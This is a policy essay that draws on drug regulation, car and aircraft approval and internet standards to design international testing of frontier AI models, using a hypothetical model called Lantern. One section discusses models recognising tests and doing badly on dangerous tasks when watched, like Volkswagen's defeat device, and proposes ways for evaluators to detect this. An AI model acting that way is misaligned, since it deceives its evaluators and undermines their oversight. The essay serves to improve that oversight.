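Delay harms patients who need a drug, and regulators have a reason to give that harm less weight. As Grabowski and Wang explain, an official can expect public blame for approving a drug that later proves dangerous, but seldom faces any for holding back a good drug for a year, because the people it would have helped can't easily be identified. By the late 1980s, the FDA's review alone took 2.6 years for a typical drug. An earlier study cited by Olson found that the American lag had reached 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 2.9 years for cancer drugs. AIDS activists were among those who forced a change.

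From 1992, drug companies paid the FDA fees to hire more reviewers, in return for review deadlines. The average review time fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 in 2002. Grabowski and Wang found no link between faster reviews and more reports of serious harm. Together with their result on launch dates, this suggests that regulators can safely cut the time an application spends in a queue, but lose some safety when they cut the time a drug is first used elsewhere.

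Harmonisation is supposed to reduce delay by letting companies apply in many countries at once. *Harmonizing health* (Dangy-Caye, Mousset and colleagues, 2025) used data from 14 large drug companies to measure the delay between a drug's first approval anywhere and the company's application in each of ten other markets. It compared the delay before each country became involved with ICH to the delay in 2022. The typical delay fell by 622 days in China, 289 in Brazil and 279 in Indonesia. It fell by only about 70 days in Saudi Arabia and Taiwan, and it grew in some countries, with the largest increase, 63%, in South Korea.

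Dangy-Caye and colleagues are cautious about attributing earlier applications to ICH membership. A government that joins ICH is often improving its regulator in other ways at the same time. China joined in 2017, but it also began to accept foreign trial data and shortened its procedure for authorising trials. Any of these changes could have persuaded companies to apply sooner. The study also has no comparison group of similar countries that stayed out, and South Korea's result shows that membership doesn't guarantee faster access. Member regulators may still interpret the same guideline differently and add local requirements.

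### Reviewing together and deciding apart

Some regulators go further and divide up the work, including those of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland, which form the Access Consortium. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) describes their process. A company sends the same evidence to each participating regulator. One regulator typically reviews a given part of the evidence, such as the human trials, and the others check its report. The regulators send the company a single list of questions, and then each makes its own decision.

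The consortium had approved 60 new drugs in this way by the end of 2023. Companies applied to its members 68 to 93 days after applying to the FDA, compared with 330 to 467 days for other drugs. Reviews became much faster only in Singapore, by 86 days, and Switzerland, by 102 days, while Canada's were five days faster. Most of the gain therefore came from companies applying sooner, and some of it may reflect which drugs they chose for the scheme.

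The FDA leads a similar scheme for cancer drugs, Project Orbis, with seven other countries. Its partners can join FDA review meetings when they receive the application at about the same time as the FDA. In the most common version, the FDA has usually made its decision by the time they receive it, so they mostly get information rather than a say. By September 2024, the FDA had approved 101 medicines through Orbis, and 88 of them had approval in at least one other country.

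Skerritt and colleagues say one benefit of these schemes is that regulators are more likely to reach the same decision. The schemes' effect on catching dangers is mixed. Staff at a small regulator can learn from the FDA's cancer specialists, which should reduce the number of problems they miss. But if one regulator reads the trials and four others read its report, a problem it overlooks is more likely to get past all five. In the formula for two evaluators, work-sharing can lower each one's miss rate while raising the correlation between their misses.

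Sharing also removes some of the benefit of foreign experience. If Australia receives an application a year earlier, its regulator has a year's less evidence from patients elsewhere. Grabowski and Wang name harmonisation as one reason the United States could no longer learn as much from Europe. Lau and Seifert's figures suggest that the two biggest agencies now gain very little evidence this way. For drugs that both approved, the EMA decided only about a month after the FDA on average, though Lau and Seifert calculated this from the year of each approval rather than the exact date. Regulators could recover part of the benefit by agreeing on the evidence early but launching a risky drug in stages.

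### Who writes the requirements

Critics of ICH object that the companies it affects help to write its guidelines. Industry associations were among its founders, and the European one, EFPIA, says in *ICH* (2020) that it hosted the first meeting. Company experts sit in the working groups, where they can argue for cheaper tests long before the public sees a draft. ICH has also been secretive. RAPS's *ICH Looks to Increase Transparency of Its Activities*, written when ICH still covered only three regions, called it "something of an opaque organization" and noted that it released no minutes.

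ICH's defenders can reply that regulators have the final say. The regulators' experts sign off the revised text after consultation (Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy, *Introduction ICH guideline development process*, a presentation published by the EMA). IFPMA, the international federation of drug companies, may appoint an expert to each working group and send delegates to the Assembly, but it has no vote there (IFPMA, 2024). The companies also know things that regulators need, such as which tests a factory can carry out reliably.

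This reply addresses formal control better than influence. Working groups are supposed to decide by consensus, and a final vote matters less if the group has already dropped a costly test from the draft. But keeping regulators separate wouldn't remove the industry's influence either. Lau and Seifert report that company fees supplied 69.2% of the FDA's budget for regulating human drugs in 2024 and were expected to supply 91.5% of the EMA's whole budget in 2025.

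Industry has also produced much of the evidence that harmonisation works. Several of Dangy-Caye's co-authors worked for the drug company Sanofi, the study of collaborative reviews had three authors, two of whom worked for Eli Lilly, and Deavin and colleagues came from GSK and other manufacturers. Their figures may well be accurate, but they mostly measure how soon companies can apply and how long approval takes. None of the three studies measures whether harmonised requirements led regulators to miss more or fewer dangers.

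The same difficulty is greater in AI governance. Frontier developers know more about their models than any government does, so they will have to help write test standards. A developer's engineers could explain which version of Lantern an institute should test and how to give the model the right tools. But they shouldn't decide how large a token budget is enough, because a small one would make their model look safer.

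### From drugs to frontier models

The common file is the part of ICH that would transfer most easily to AI, and it resembles the standard summary that Christoph proposes for evaluations. North and South could each add a short regional module, like the first module of a drug application, and decide separately, so neither institute would have to adopt the other's threshold.

AI institutes could be even more independent than drug regulators because they can test the model themselves, whereas drug regulators mostly judge trials that the company has run. If North and South both read the same report from Lantern's developer, they are like two drug agencies reading the same trial. Building separate cyber ranges would give them a second experiment, which drug regulators can rarely afford.

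The ICH guidelines themselves are a less useful template because they build on methods that regulators already understood. A clinical trial records outcomes in patients who resemble those who will take the drug, whereas frontier model tests measure what a model can do in a simulation, and evaluators still disagree about how to use those results to predict the harm it would cause. A detailed world standard written now could entrench a poor method. ICH's pace would make this worse, since its storage guideline took 19 months to go from draft to final version, and a cyber range that no model can beat can become too easy in less than a year.

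A drug also stays much the same after approval, while a developer can update a model every few weeks, and users can get more out of an unchanged model with better tools or a larger token budget. Companies do change how they make drugs, and Deavin and colleagues report that getting such a change approved around the world can take three to five years because each country applies its own rules. If every region had to approve every update to Lantern in the same way, the developer would either stop fixing its safeguards or make changes without seeking approval. A rule for AI would need to specify which changes require a new test, and this would be a good thing for regions to agree on early.

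The biggest difference is in who suffers from a bad decision. When the FDA approved aducanumab, the EMA could still protect patients in Europe. Most harm from a drug falls on the people who take it, so regulators can disagree without much risk to each other's patients, although overuse of an antibiotic in one country can breed resistant bacteria that spread to others. Lantern's release in South, by contrast, could harm people in North whatever North had decided. Separate decisions on frontier models therefore require a way for one authority's objection to delay release elsewhere, which drug regulators have mostly managed without.

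For the same reason, regulators would learn less from foreign use of an AI model than from foreign use of a medicine. They can count a medicine's side effects as they appear among thousands of patients and act before more people are harmed. With Lantern, the first serious case might be the attack that the test was meant to prevent. Staged release could still reveal more common kinds of misuse, such as fraud, especially if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it.

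Even drug regulators are cautious about accepting each other's decisions when a product is new. Britain can approve a drug within 60 days based on a foreign approval, but Skerritt and colleagues note that this procedure excludes drugs with a first-in-class active substance, cell and tissue therapies, and drugs with only conditional approval elsewhere. New Zealand has proposed a similar procedure that would require approval from two major regulators. Both countries trust foreign regulators most with familiar kinds of products, which frontier models seldom are.

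## Cars and aircraft: recognising another authority's approval

Car regulators go much further than drug regulators in accepting each other's decisions. Once one authority has approved a headlamp or a braking system under a UN rule, dozens of other countries have to accept it without retesting. Aircraft regulators issue their own certificates, but they often rely heavily on the work of the manufacturer's home regulator. Both systems have had notorious failures, with Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX, and investigators have documented both in detail.

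### How type approval works

The main treaty on cars dates from 1958. Its members include the EU, Japan, South Korea and Britain, but not the United States or China. Most of them use type approval, in which an authority approves a design after a laboratory has tested a sample of it. The revised treaty text that the United Nations (2016) published sets out the procedure. For a new headlamp it works like this:

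1. The manufacturer applies to an approval authority in a country that applies the UN's headlamp rules.
2. A technical service, meaning a laboratory the authority has designated, tests a sample by the method in those rules.
3. The authority approves the type if the sample passes and the factory can reliably make identical copies.
4. The manufacturer certifies that every headlamp it sells matches the approved one.
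5. Other countries that apply the headlamp rules accept the approval and can't ask for more tests, documents or markings.

The members adopt a new UN Regulation unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, but any country can decline to apply it, or stop applying it later with a year's notice. A country can also keep its own rules, provided it accepts a UN approval as an alternative.

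If a country finds that an approved product breaks the technical rules, it tells the authority that approved it. That authority has three months, or up to six if nobody objects, to get the fault corrected. If the fault isn't corrected by then, the authority must withdraw the approval. Other countries can ban the product from their own markets in the meantime. Authorities must also list the approvals they have refused or withdrawn, but only when another country asks.

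The agreement therefore fixes the test method, the threshold and the legal consequence, while the manufacturer can choose which authority handles the application.

### Self-certification and the 1998 Agreement

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the government doesn't approve designs before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys some of the cars, tests them, investigates defects and can order recalls. For pollution, however, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model. The Congressional Research Service (2014) describes the American and European systems for approving new engines as similar.

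In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, so no American authority issues a safety approval that other countries could recognise. VDA, the German carmakers' association, says this keeps the United States out of the 1958 Agreement.

The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the establishing of global technical regulations for wheeled vehicles* (1998) lets countries share technical rules without recognising each other's approvals. It could take effect only once the European Community, Japan and the United States had all joined, which they had by August 2000. China joined soon afterwards. A country that votes for a global regulation must consider adopting it but can decide not to, and it never has to accept another country's certificate. The agreement also allows different levels of stringency, mainly for developing countries, so members can use the same test with different thresholds.

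International cooperation on frontier model testing currently looks most like the 1998 Agreement. NAAIMES members share advice on methods, but none has to accept another's results. Unlike NAAIMES, the 1998 Agreement has the advantage of including China. California's AI law is closer to self-certification, except that no state agency routinely tests models after release.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

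Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Regulators in Europe and the United States measured these emissions in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds. The test was easy to recognise because the wheels turned for twenty minutes or more while the steering wheel hardly moved.

The EPA found that Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. If the readings matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls in full. On the road it reduced them, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the American limit, according to the EPA allegations summarised in the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017).

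The American case concerned about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, as European Sources Online reports. Volkswagen put similar software in roughly 11 million cars worldwide, about 8.5 million of them in Europe.

At first, American regulators did no better than European ones, and the EPA certified these cars year after year. The American and European tests had different limits and speed patterns, but both ran cars on rollers, so the same trick worked on both and the regulators' misses were correlated.

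### How outsiders exposed it

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, knew that European diesels polluted far more on the road than in laboratory tests. It expected cars built for stricter American limits to do better and paid West Virginia University to check. In 2013 the university's engineers fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them around California. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times.

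After the group published the results in May 2014, the California Air Resources Board began its own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that December, but the Board found they still polluted too much. The Board and the EPA then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it could explain the difference. Volkswagen admitted on 3 September 2015 that it had used a defeat device, the legal term for such software, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

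Having two regions with different rules helped here, because the researchers tested American cars to compare them with European ones. But the comparison would have achieved little if regulators hadn't been able to block the next year's models. A single world regulator could also have ordered road tests, though Europe's record suggests it might not have.

### What European authorities knew

The inquiry found that the European Commission and national authorities had known about the gap between laboratory and road emissions since at least 2004–2005. The Commission's scientists confirmed it from 2010–2011, and in a 2013 report they raised the possibility of defeat devices. Commission officials called the results "a clear case of hard cycle beating". American regulators had already found defeat devices in cars in 1995 and in lorries in 1998.

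Even so, European officials mostly blamed the unrealistic laboratory test. No national authority looked for a defeat device before September 2015, and none ran any test except the standard one when approving a car. The inquiry accepted that a different test might not have proved cheating, but said it could have revealed suspicious behaviour.

Other manufacturers had designed cars around the test too. Some cars' pollution controls worked fully only near laboratory temperatures, and others became less effective after about the length of the test. The inquiry concluded that most diesel vehicles seemed to use such strategies. Most manufacturers said they relied on exemptions from the ban, such as one for protecting the engine from damage, and the courts had not yet decided whether they were right.

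The EU's 28 national authorities together caught no more than a single authority would have, because they all used the same test and mutual recognition gave 27 of them little reason to check a car that another had approved.

Legislators told the Commission in 2007 to keep the test under review, but road tests with portable equipment became part of type approval only in 2017. The inquiry blamed the Commission for a lack of political will, and several governments, including those of Italy, Spain and France, for postponing a vote. Industry experts made up more than half of the working group and repeatedly reopened settled questions. When introduced, the road test let cars emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, although the legal limit was 80.

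Europe's new laboratory test, also introduced in 2017, was developed under the 1998 Agreement. It is more realistic than the old test, but the car still stands on rollers, and software could detect this test too.

### Choosing an authority

The inquiry found that a carmaker could take a new model to whichever national authority and laboratory interpreted the rules most flexibly or charged the lowest fees. No effective system stopped a carmaker from trying a second country after a refusal, or a second laboratory after a failed test. Carmakers also paid the laboratories for the tests, and in some countries the same laboratories sold them advice on how to win approval.

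This shows that carmakers could shop around, but the inquiry didn't count how often they did. The campaign group T&E says in *EU cave in on vehicle trade rules will cost European lives* that German bodies approve 69% of the RAM pick-up trucks that enter the EU through a route intended for unusual vehicles, and Dutch bodies approve another 30%. This concentration may mean that those bodies are more lenient than others, or just that importers find their countries convenient.

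A country that suspected a problem also had limited power to act, because only the authority that had approved a car could effectively withdraw the approval. When the inquiry reported in March 2017, member states had not penalised any manufacturer over the affair or withdrawn any approvals. By then, Volkswagen had agreed to two multi-billion-dollar settlements in the United States.

European carmakers were already selling diesels in the United States under much lower emissions limits. They could build different versions for the two markets, so the American limits did not spread to their European cars in the way the Brussels effect describes for EU rules.

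### Regulation (EU) 2018/858

In April 2017 Parliament called for stronger EU oversight and quick adoption of a new law on type approval, as the European Commission (2017) recorded in its response. The result was Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. It keeps mutual recognition but adds several checks:

- Each country has to test vehicles already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 vehicles registered the year before. A country with 2.8 million registrations would run at least 70.
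- The Commission can test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU, and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.
- A country can restrict a dangerous or non-compliant vehicle on its own territory without waiting for the authority that approved it.
- The Commission periodically reviews the work of national approval authorities.
- Authorities and laboratories can demand access to a vehicle's software.

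Software access may help less than it seems to. Experts told the inquiry that the code was too complex for inspection to find defeat devices reliably. Unpredictable tests are more promising, and in January 2017 the Commission advised authorities to vary the standard conditions in ways manufacturers couldn't foresee.

Carmakers can still choose their approval authority, but a lenient approval is worth less if another authority may test the car later and order a recall. Germany had also wanted to tighten the 1958 Agreement. According to a 2016 record of the UN's vehicle forum on the website GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked for stricter approval procedures because of recent cases of non-compliance. It then had to support the existing draft because a majority of EU countries had voted for it.

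### Comparing two rulebooks by their injuries

If American and European cars are equally safe, each side could accept the other's cars without loss of safety. Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2015) tested whether they are in *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*. The researchers came mainly from the University of Michigan and SAFER, a Swedish research centre, and an American carmakers' association paid for the work.

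The Spokesman-Review gives estimates of 39,345 road deaths in the United States in 2024 and about 19,800 in the EU, but these totals can't show whose vehicle standards are safer, because Americans drive farther, on different roads and in larger vehicles. Flannagan and colleagues therefore separated the risk of injury in a given crash from the number and types of crashes people have.

The researchers used detailed crash records from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and a joint European project, and kept only similar kinds of crashes involving vehicles from model year 2003 or later. They built separate statistical models for American and European vehicles to estimate the chance that a front-seat occupant aged 13 or over would be seriously injured or killed. For front and side crashes, the models accounted for how suddenly the vehicle changed speed, the direction of impact, the occupant's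 age, seat-belt use and several other factors. Finally, the researchers applied both regions' models to the same American crashes and then to the same European ones.

| Crashes | Risk in US-specification vehicles | Risk in EU-specification vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Front and side, American | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Front and side, European | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Rollover, American | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollover, European | 6.7% | 10.3% |

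European vehicles seemed to protect people better in front and side crashes, and American vehicles did better in rollovers, so which was safer overall would depend on how often vehicles roll over. On these estimates, US-specification vehicles would have the lower total risk if rollovers made up more than about 17% of the American crashes, or 27% of the European ones.

The results for mirrors and headlamps were also mixed. European mirrors seemed to prevent more lane-change crashes on the driver's side, but only two European countries had usable data. To study headlamps, the researchers compared pedestrian deaths shortly before and after the clocks changed, when the same hour goes from dark to light. Darkness added less risk in the United States than in Europe, perhaps because American headlamps light up pedestrians better, but the difference could be due to chance.

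The estimates in the table are very uncertain. In European front and side crashes, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 8.4 percentage points in favour of European vehicles to 5.9 points against them. A separate test did reject the hypothesis that the injury models for the two regions were identical. Even if the differences are real, the rules may not have caused them. Regulations set only a minimum, and consumer crash ratings or buyers' preferences may have made the designs differ.

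The owners of the European data couldn't share their raw records, so the researchers measured how well each of 193,563 candidate models for front and side crashes fitted each European dataset separately, then added up the results. AI institutes will face the same problem. Those that keep their test tasks secret could run an agreed analysis on their own results and share only the output.

### The EU and US commitment on car standards

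The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025) announced a trade framework that August, in which the US and EU said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. *US tariffs deal stokes 'monster' pick-up fears in Europe* points out that the statement didn't specify which standards or when, and quotes a Commission spokesman who ruled out lowering EU standards. Argus Media's *EU holds line on car CO2 goals ahead of US talks* (2025) reported that any change would also require amending EU law, and predicted that the talks would focus on how each side tests and certifies cars.

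The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects in *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe’s roads* that American rules don't guarantee automated emergency braking, lane-keeping assistance or pedestrian protection. Flannagan and colleagues measured injuries to vehicle occupants and considered pedestrians only in connection with headlamps, so their study doesn't answer this objection.

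Japan agreed in 2025 to accept, without further tests, American-built cars that meet US safety standards. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) and other groups urged the EU not to do the same. South Korea began more cautiously in 2012, when it accepted up to 25,000 such cars a year from each manufacturer. It later doubled this quota and agreed in 2025 to abolish it. A quota limits the damage if recognition is a mistake. Limiting the damage would be much harder with AI, because one release can reach millions of people.

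The EU and the United States seem to intend mutual recognition for cars but not yet to have agreed on it. A Commission spokesperson told WardsAuto that EU approval rules would reflect mutual recognition once the two sides had agreed on it. Meanwhile, they are arguing about pick-ups. *EU rules on pick-up trucks draw US automaker pushback* (Vimal, 2026) reported in April that American carmakers were objecting to planned changes in the EU's rules for approving individual vehicles. In June the EU adopted two regulations to carry out its trade deal with the United States, but these implement its tariff commitments (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026). The BusinessEurope and U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) statement of 22 July welcomed the framework's implementation and asked both governments to keep working on the remaining trade barriers.

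### The 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators usually let the manufacturer's home authority lead. For a new Boeing aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates that decision. EASA examines the features it considers new or risky, accepts much of the FAA's other work and issues its own certificate. This is reliance rather than mutual recognition. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month.

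The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could activate it repeatedly. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees in an early safety analysis to 2.5 degrees on delivered aircraft. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and a later review by experts from ten aviation authorities found that the agency didn't know enough about MCAS to assess it properly. EASA's validation didn't catch the problem either.

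A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. In all, 346 people died. No authority banned the aircraft after the first crash, but after the second they acted within days:

- **11 March:** China grounded it first, followed by Indonesia. The FAA said that the aircraft was still airworthy.
- **12 March:** Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU, among others, stopped flights.
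- **13 March:** Canada grounded it, and the United States did so a few hours later.

China acted because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed during take-off or climb within five months. The FAA waited until satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site linked the two crashes. The authority that knew most about the aircraft was one of the last to ground it, perhaps partly because doing so meant questioning its own certificate. The aircraft had no further crashes in the two days between China's decision and the FAA's, so the earlier bans may not have saved any lives, but foreign regulators couldn't have known that when they imposed them.

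EASA insisted on approving the repaired aircraft's design changes itself rather than simply accepting the FAA's approval. It also reviewed the flight controls more broadly and carried out its own test flights. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later, in January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023, though trade tensions may account for part of that delay.

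The FAA had already required the main repair, which made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often it could act. EASA's separate review led to smaller improvements. Like Canada, it allowed pilots to switch off a false stall warning that could distract them, and Boeing agreed to work on making the aircraft more resistant to sensor faults. EASA also began to examine other new American aircraft more closely. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification to manufacturers.

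MCAS shows why AI evaluators need to know which version they are assessing. If Lantern's developer gives an institute an early copy and then trains the model further, even a thorough report on that copy could be as misleading as a safety analysis based on 0.6 degrees. Comparing the digital fingerprints of two copies is an easy way to confirm that the weights haven't changed. The tools and safeguards around the weights are harder to check because a developer can change them every day.

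### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. This poses a problem much like Volkswagen's software, which detected when a car was being tested on rollers. Lantern may similarly recognise that a simulated hospital with 25 machines, no staff and no patients is artificial.

This kind of cheating could be harder to detect in an AI model than in a car. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, so investigators had code to find. A model could learn during training to do badly on dangerous tasks when it recognises a test, without anyone at the developer intending it. Investigators would then have to look for the behaviour in billions of numerical weights.

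Three methods from the Volkswagen case could still help. The university compared the same cars under different conditions, and evaluators could similarly give Lantern matched tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. They could vary the tasks unpredictably, as the Commission advised for cars. The university didn't need Volkswagen's cooperation to test a Jetta, and evaluators could likewise open accounts as ordinary customers to check that the developer isn't giving official testers a different version.

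Road tests worked well for cars because every journey produces exhaust. Lantern's customers will mostly ask for help with emails and spreadsheets, so even perfect monitoring of ordinary use would reveal little about whether the model could take over a hospital network. No institute can responsibly let it attack a real hospital to find out. Evaluators can make their simulations more realistic, but they have no equivalent of a road test.

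This makes it risky to copy the 1958 Agreement's ban on further tests. If North had to accept South's approval of Lantern without retesting it, North could not run the unusual test that finds the problem. A safer agreement would let any member retest a model at any time and require the approving authority to respond by a deadline, as the car agreement does. It would also notify every member of refusals automatically.

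### Standards without accident records

Car safety rules draw on decades of accident records. Engineers can choose a limit for the force on a crash-test dummy's chest because they have compared such forces with injuries in real people. Even with these records, Flannagan and colleagues couldn't say precisely how much protection American and European vehicles gave. Frontier models have no comparable record, so nobody can yet check whether crossing North's threshold implies a similar risk of harm to crossing South's.

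Until such a record exists, regions can more safely recognise each other's measurements than each other's release decisions, because a second institute can repeat a test to check the result.

Regions lack comparable records of AI incidents, but they could begin building them now by agreeing on how to report incidents. Flannagan and colleagues had to reconcile different countries' definitions of damage, road types and crash severity before they could compare any vehicles. The EU and California already define a reportable AI incident differently, and the longer they do so, the more records somebody will have to reconcile later.

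## Internet and cryptographic standards: voluntary rules used everywhere

The 1958 car agreement spreads common rules by obliging its members to accept each other's approvals. Internet standards have spread further without any such obligation. No authority approves web browsers before release, and no treaty requires networks to use particular protocols (rules for exchanging data), yet computers in nearly every country use the same ones. If methods for testing frontier models could spread the same way, governments might not need to negotiate a treaty about them.

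### How the IETF makes a standard

Most of the internet's core protocols come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986. Anyone can take part. The IETF has participants rather than members, and it treats them as individuals even when a company pays for their time. A proposal can go through four stages, which Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, set out in a draft revision of the rules:

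1. Somebody posts a draft online, where anyone can read and criticise it. A draft that nobody changes for six months expires.
2. A working group revises the draft until its chair finds that there is "rough consensus".
3. The IETF's steering group reviews the text and approves it as a Proposed Standard.
4. If several independent versions work together and people have used them successfully, the steering group can make it a full Internet Standard.

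The IETF's motto, "rough consensus and running code", comes from a 1992 talk by David Clark. A Proposed Standard usually doesn't need running code, although having some helps. *Characterization of Proposed Standards* (Kolkman, 2014) says that most popular protocols never go beyond that stage. The main test of a protocol is whether companies decide to build it into their products.

The chair determines rough consensus by weighing objections instead of counting supporters. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the example of a group in which 100 people support a protocol and a few object that it will congest the network. There is no consensus if nobody answers the objection. But once the group has answered an objection, the objector can't prevent consensus by recruiting 100 colleagues from the sales department. Participants sometimes hum instead of raising their hands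 so that the chair can gauge opinion without appearing to hold a vote.

This rule would suit evaluation methods. Suppose a group is drafting a cyber test, and 100 participants, many of them developers' employees, favour a budget of 5 million tokens per attempt. Five evaluators point out that models have completed long attacks only with much larger budgets. The five would lose a vote, but under the IETF's rule the chair couldn't go ahead until somebody had answered their objection. But the rule depends heavily on the chair's judgment, and Resnick complains that IETF groups increasingly behave as if they were voting. Some objectors give up from exhaustion, and others agree to ignore the flaws in a rival proposal if its supporters ignore the flaws in theirs.

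Nobody has to use an IETF standard. IETF participants often tell newcomers that there are no standards police, and Nottingham (2024), in *There Are No Standards Police*, estimates that hundreds of standards have failed to catch on for every success like HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. He thinks this is healthy because, when people can ignore a bad standard, the drafters don't have to get everything right the first time, and companies and governments have less reason to fight over the text.

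### OSI and TCP/IP

The state-led alternative was to set standards through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments. In the 1970s its telephone and telegraph committee, the CCITT, set standards for the monopolies that ran most countries' telephone networks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, in 1975 an international group of researchers sent the committee a design for linking computer networks, but the committee, dominated by telephone engineers, rejected it as too risky and untested. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and went to work for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn directed the development of the protocols now called TCP/IP.

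Many of the other researchers joined a more ambitious project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which began in 1977 at the International Organization for Standardization and later allied with the CCITT. Each OSI standard had to pass through four formal stages. Delegates from ten countries came to the first full meeting, all with commercial interests or favourite projects to defend. The computer engineers wanted to send each packet of data separately, while the telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first. They settled the argument by including both options, which made OSI larger and more complicated.

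OSI had nearly all the official support. European governments backed it, and in 1988 the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy only computers that used it, starting in August 1990. TCP/IP had still won by the mid-1990s. The Internet Hall of Fame (2015) blames OSI's slow committees and points out that some of its standards were never fully implemented, while the internet's engineers kept testing prototypes.

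But the US government also helped TCP/IP succeed. ARPA paid for TCP/IP and helped fund its inclusion in a popular operating system. On 1 January 1983, it stopped supporting the old protocol on its own network, so its contractors had to switch. Companies could then use TCP/IP for free, whereas they had to buy OSI's standards on paper, one copy at a time. Chiappa (2013), an engineer commenting on the IEEE Spectrum article in *OSI*, adds that TCP/IP's head start in users mattered a great deal. The US government succeeded when it paid for working software and required a small group to use it, but failed when it told a large group to buy something unfinished.

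The official route also produced standards that lasted. Web browsers still check a site's identity using X.509, a certificate format the CCITT published in 1988.

### Why networks reward a common standard

A network becomes more useful as more people join it. If 90 offices use one protocol and 10 use an incompatible one, a new office can reach 90 others with the first but only 10 with the second. It will probably choose the first even if the second is slightly better, which gives the next office even more reason to do the same.

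Safety tests offer no such reward, since using the same test in North and South doesn't make Lantern work any better in South. Suppose ten regions each have one frontier developer. Testing a region's model thoroughly costs that region 10 and prevents harm worth 30, spread evenly across all ten regions, so the region itself gains only 3. If all ten regions test, each gains 30 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 20. But a region that doesn't test while the other nine do gains 27 at no cost. Testing therefore leaves a region 7 worse off than not testing, however many other regions test.

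Security protocols have a milder version of this problem. A company can publish records that show which servers may send its email, but much of the benefit goes to other people's email providers, which can spot forgeries more easily. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) explains that such a protocol may need a critical mass of users before it is worth adopting. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), adoption of DNSSEC, which protects the internet's directory of names from forgery, is still below 10% two decades after its introduction, partly because of collective action problems.

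Outside pressure can help a voluntary standard spread. *Architectural innovation* (2012) notes that a plan to stop networks from hijacking each other's traffic needed regulation or subsidies to get started. A later system, RPKI, lets the holders of internet addresses sign statements showing which networks may announce those addresses. Few networks used it at first, and *RPKI* (2024) traces its growth to 2018, when the regional bodies that hand out addresses began promoting it and large networks began trying it.

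Large customers could similarly reward safety tests by refusing to buy a model without a result from an agreed method. But companies would mainly ask about risks to themselves. A hospital that buys Lantern to write letters gains little protection from a criminal gang that rents the same model, so governments would probably have to demand tests for risks to others when they buy AI.

### Weak encryption for foreign customers

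One region's weaker version of a product can endanger everyone, as happened with encryption. In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption much like a weapon. American companies could sell it at home, but most products for export had to use short keys that intelligence agencies could break. Browsers used a method called RSA to agree on a secret key with a website, and exported products could use RSA keys of at most 512 bits. Netscape therefore made one browser with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for foreigners. Because the same websites had to serve both, the web's shared encryption protocol included a weak "export-grade" option.

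The government lifted most of these limits by 2000, but many programmers left the export-grade option in their software. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK that used it:

1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption. An attacker on the same network changes the request to ask for the export-grade kind.
2. The website still supports the old option, so it sends a 512-bit key.
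3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the short key even though it never asked for one.
4. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or change what passes between the two.

Breaking one key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same weak key until they were restarted, so breaking one key could expose many visitors. More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade requests. These included the public website of the NSA, one of the agencies the export rules had been meant to help.

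Another team announced a related attack, Logjam, in May 2015. It forced browsers and websites to use an export-grade version of a different method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and it did not need the browser bug because the weakness was in the protocol itself. Of the popular websites that still supported this option, 82% used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.

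Logjam is evidence against both weakening standards for particular regions and making them too uniform. The export rules created the short keys, but attacking them would have taken much more computation if each website had chosen its own prime.

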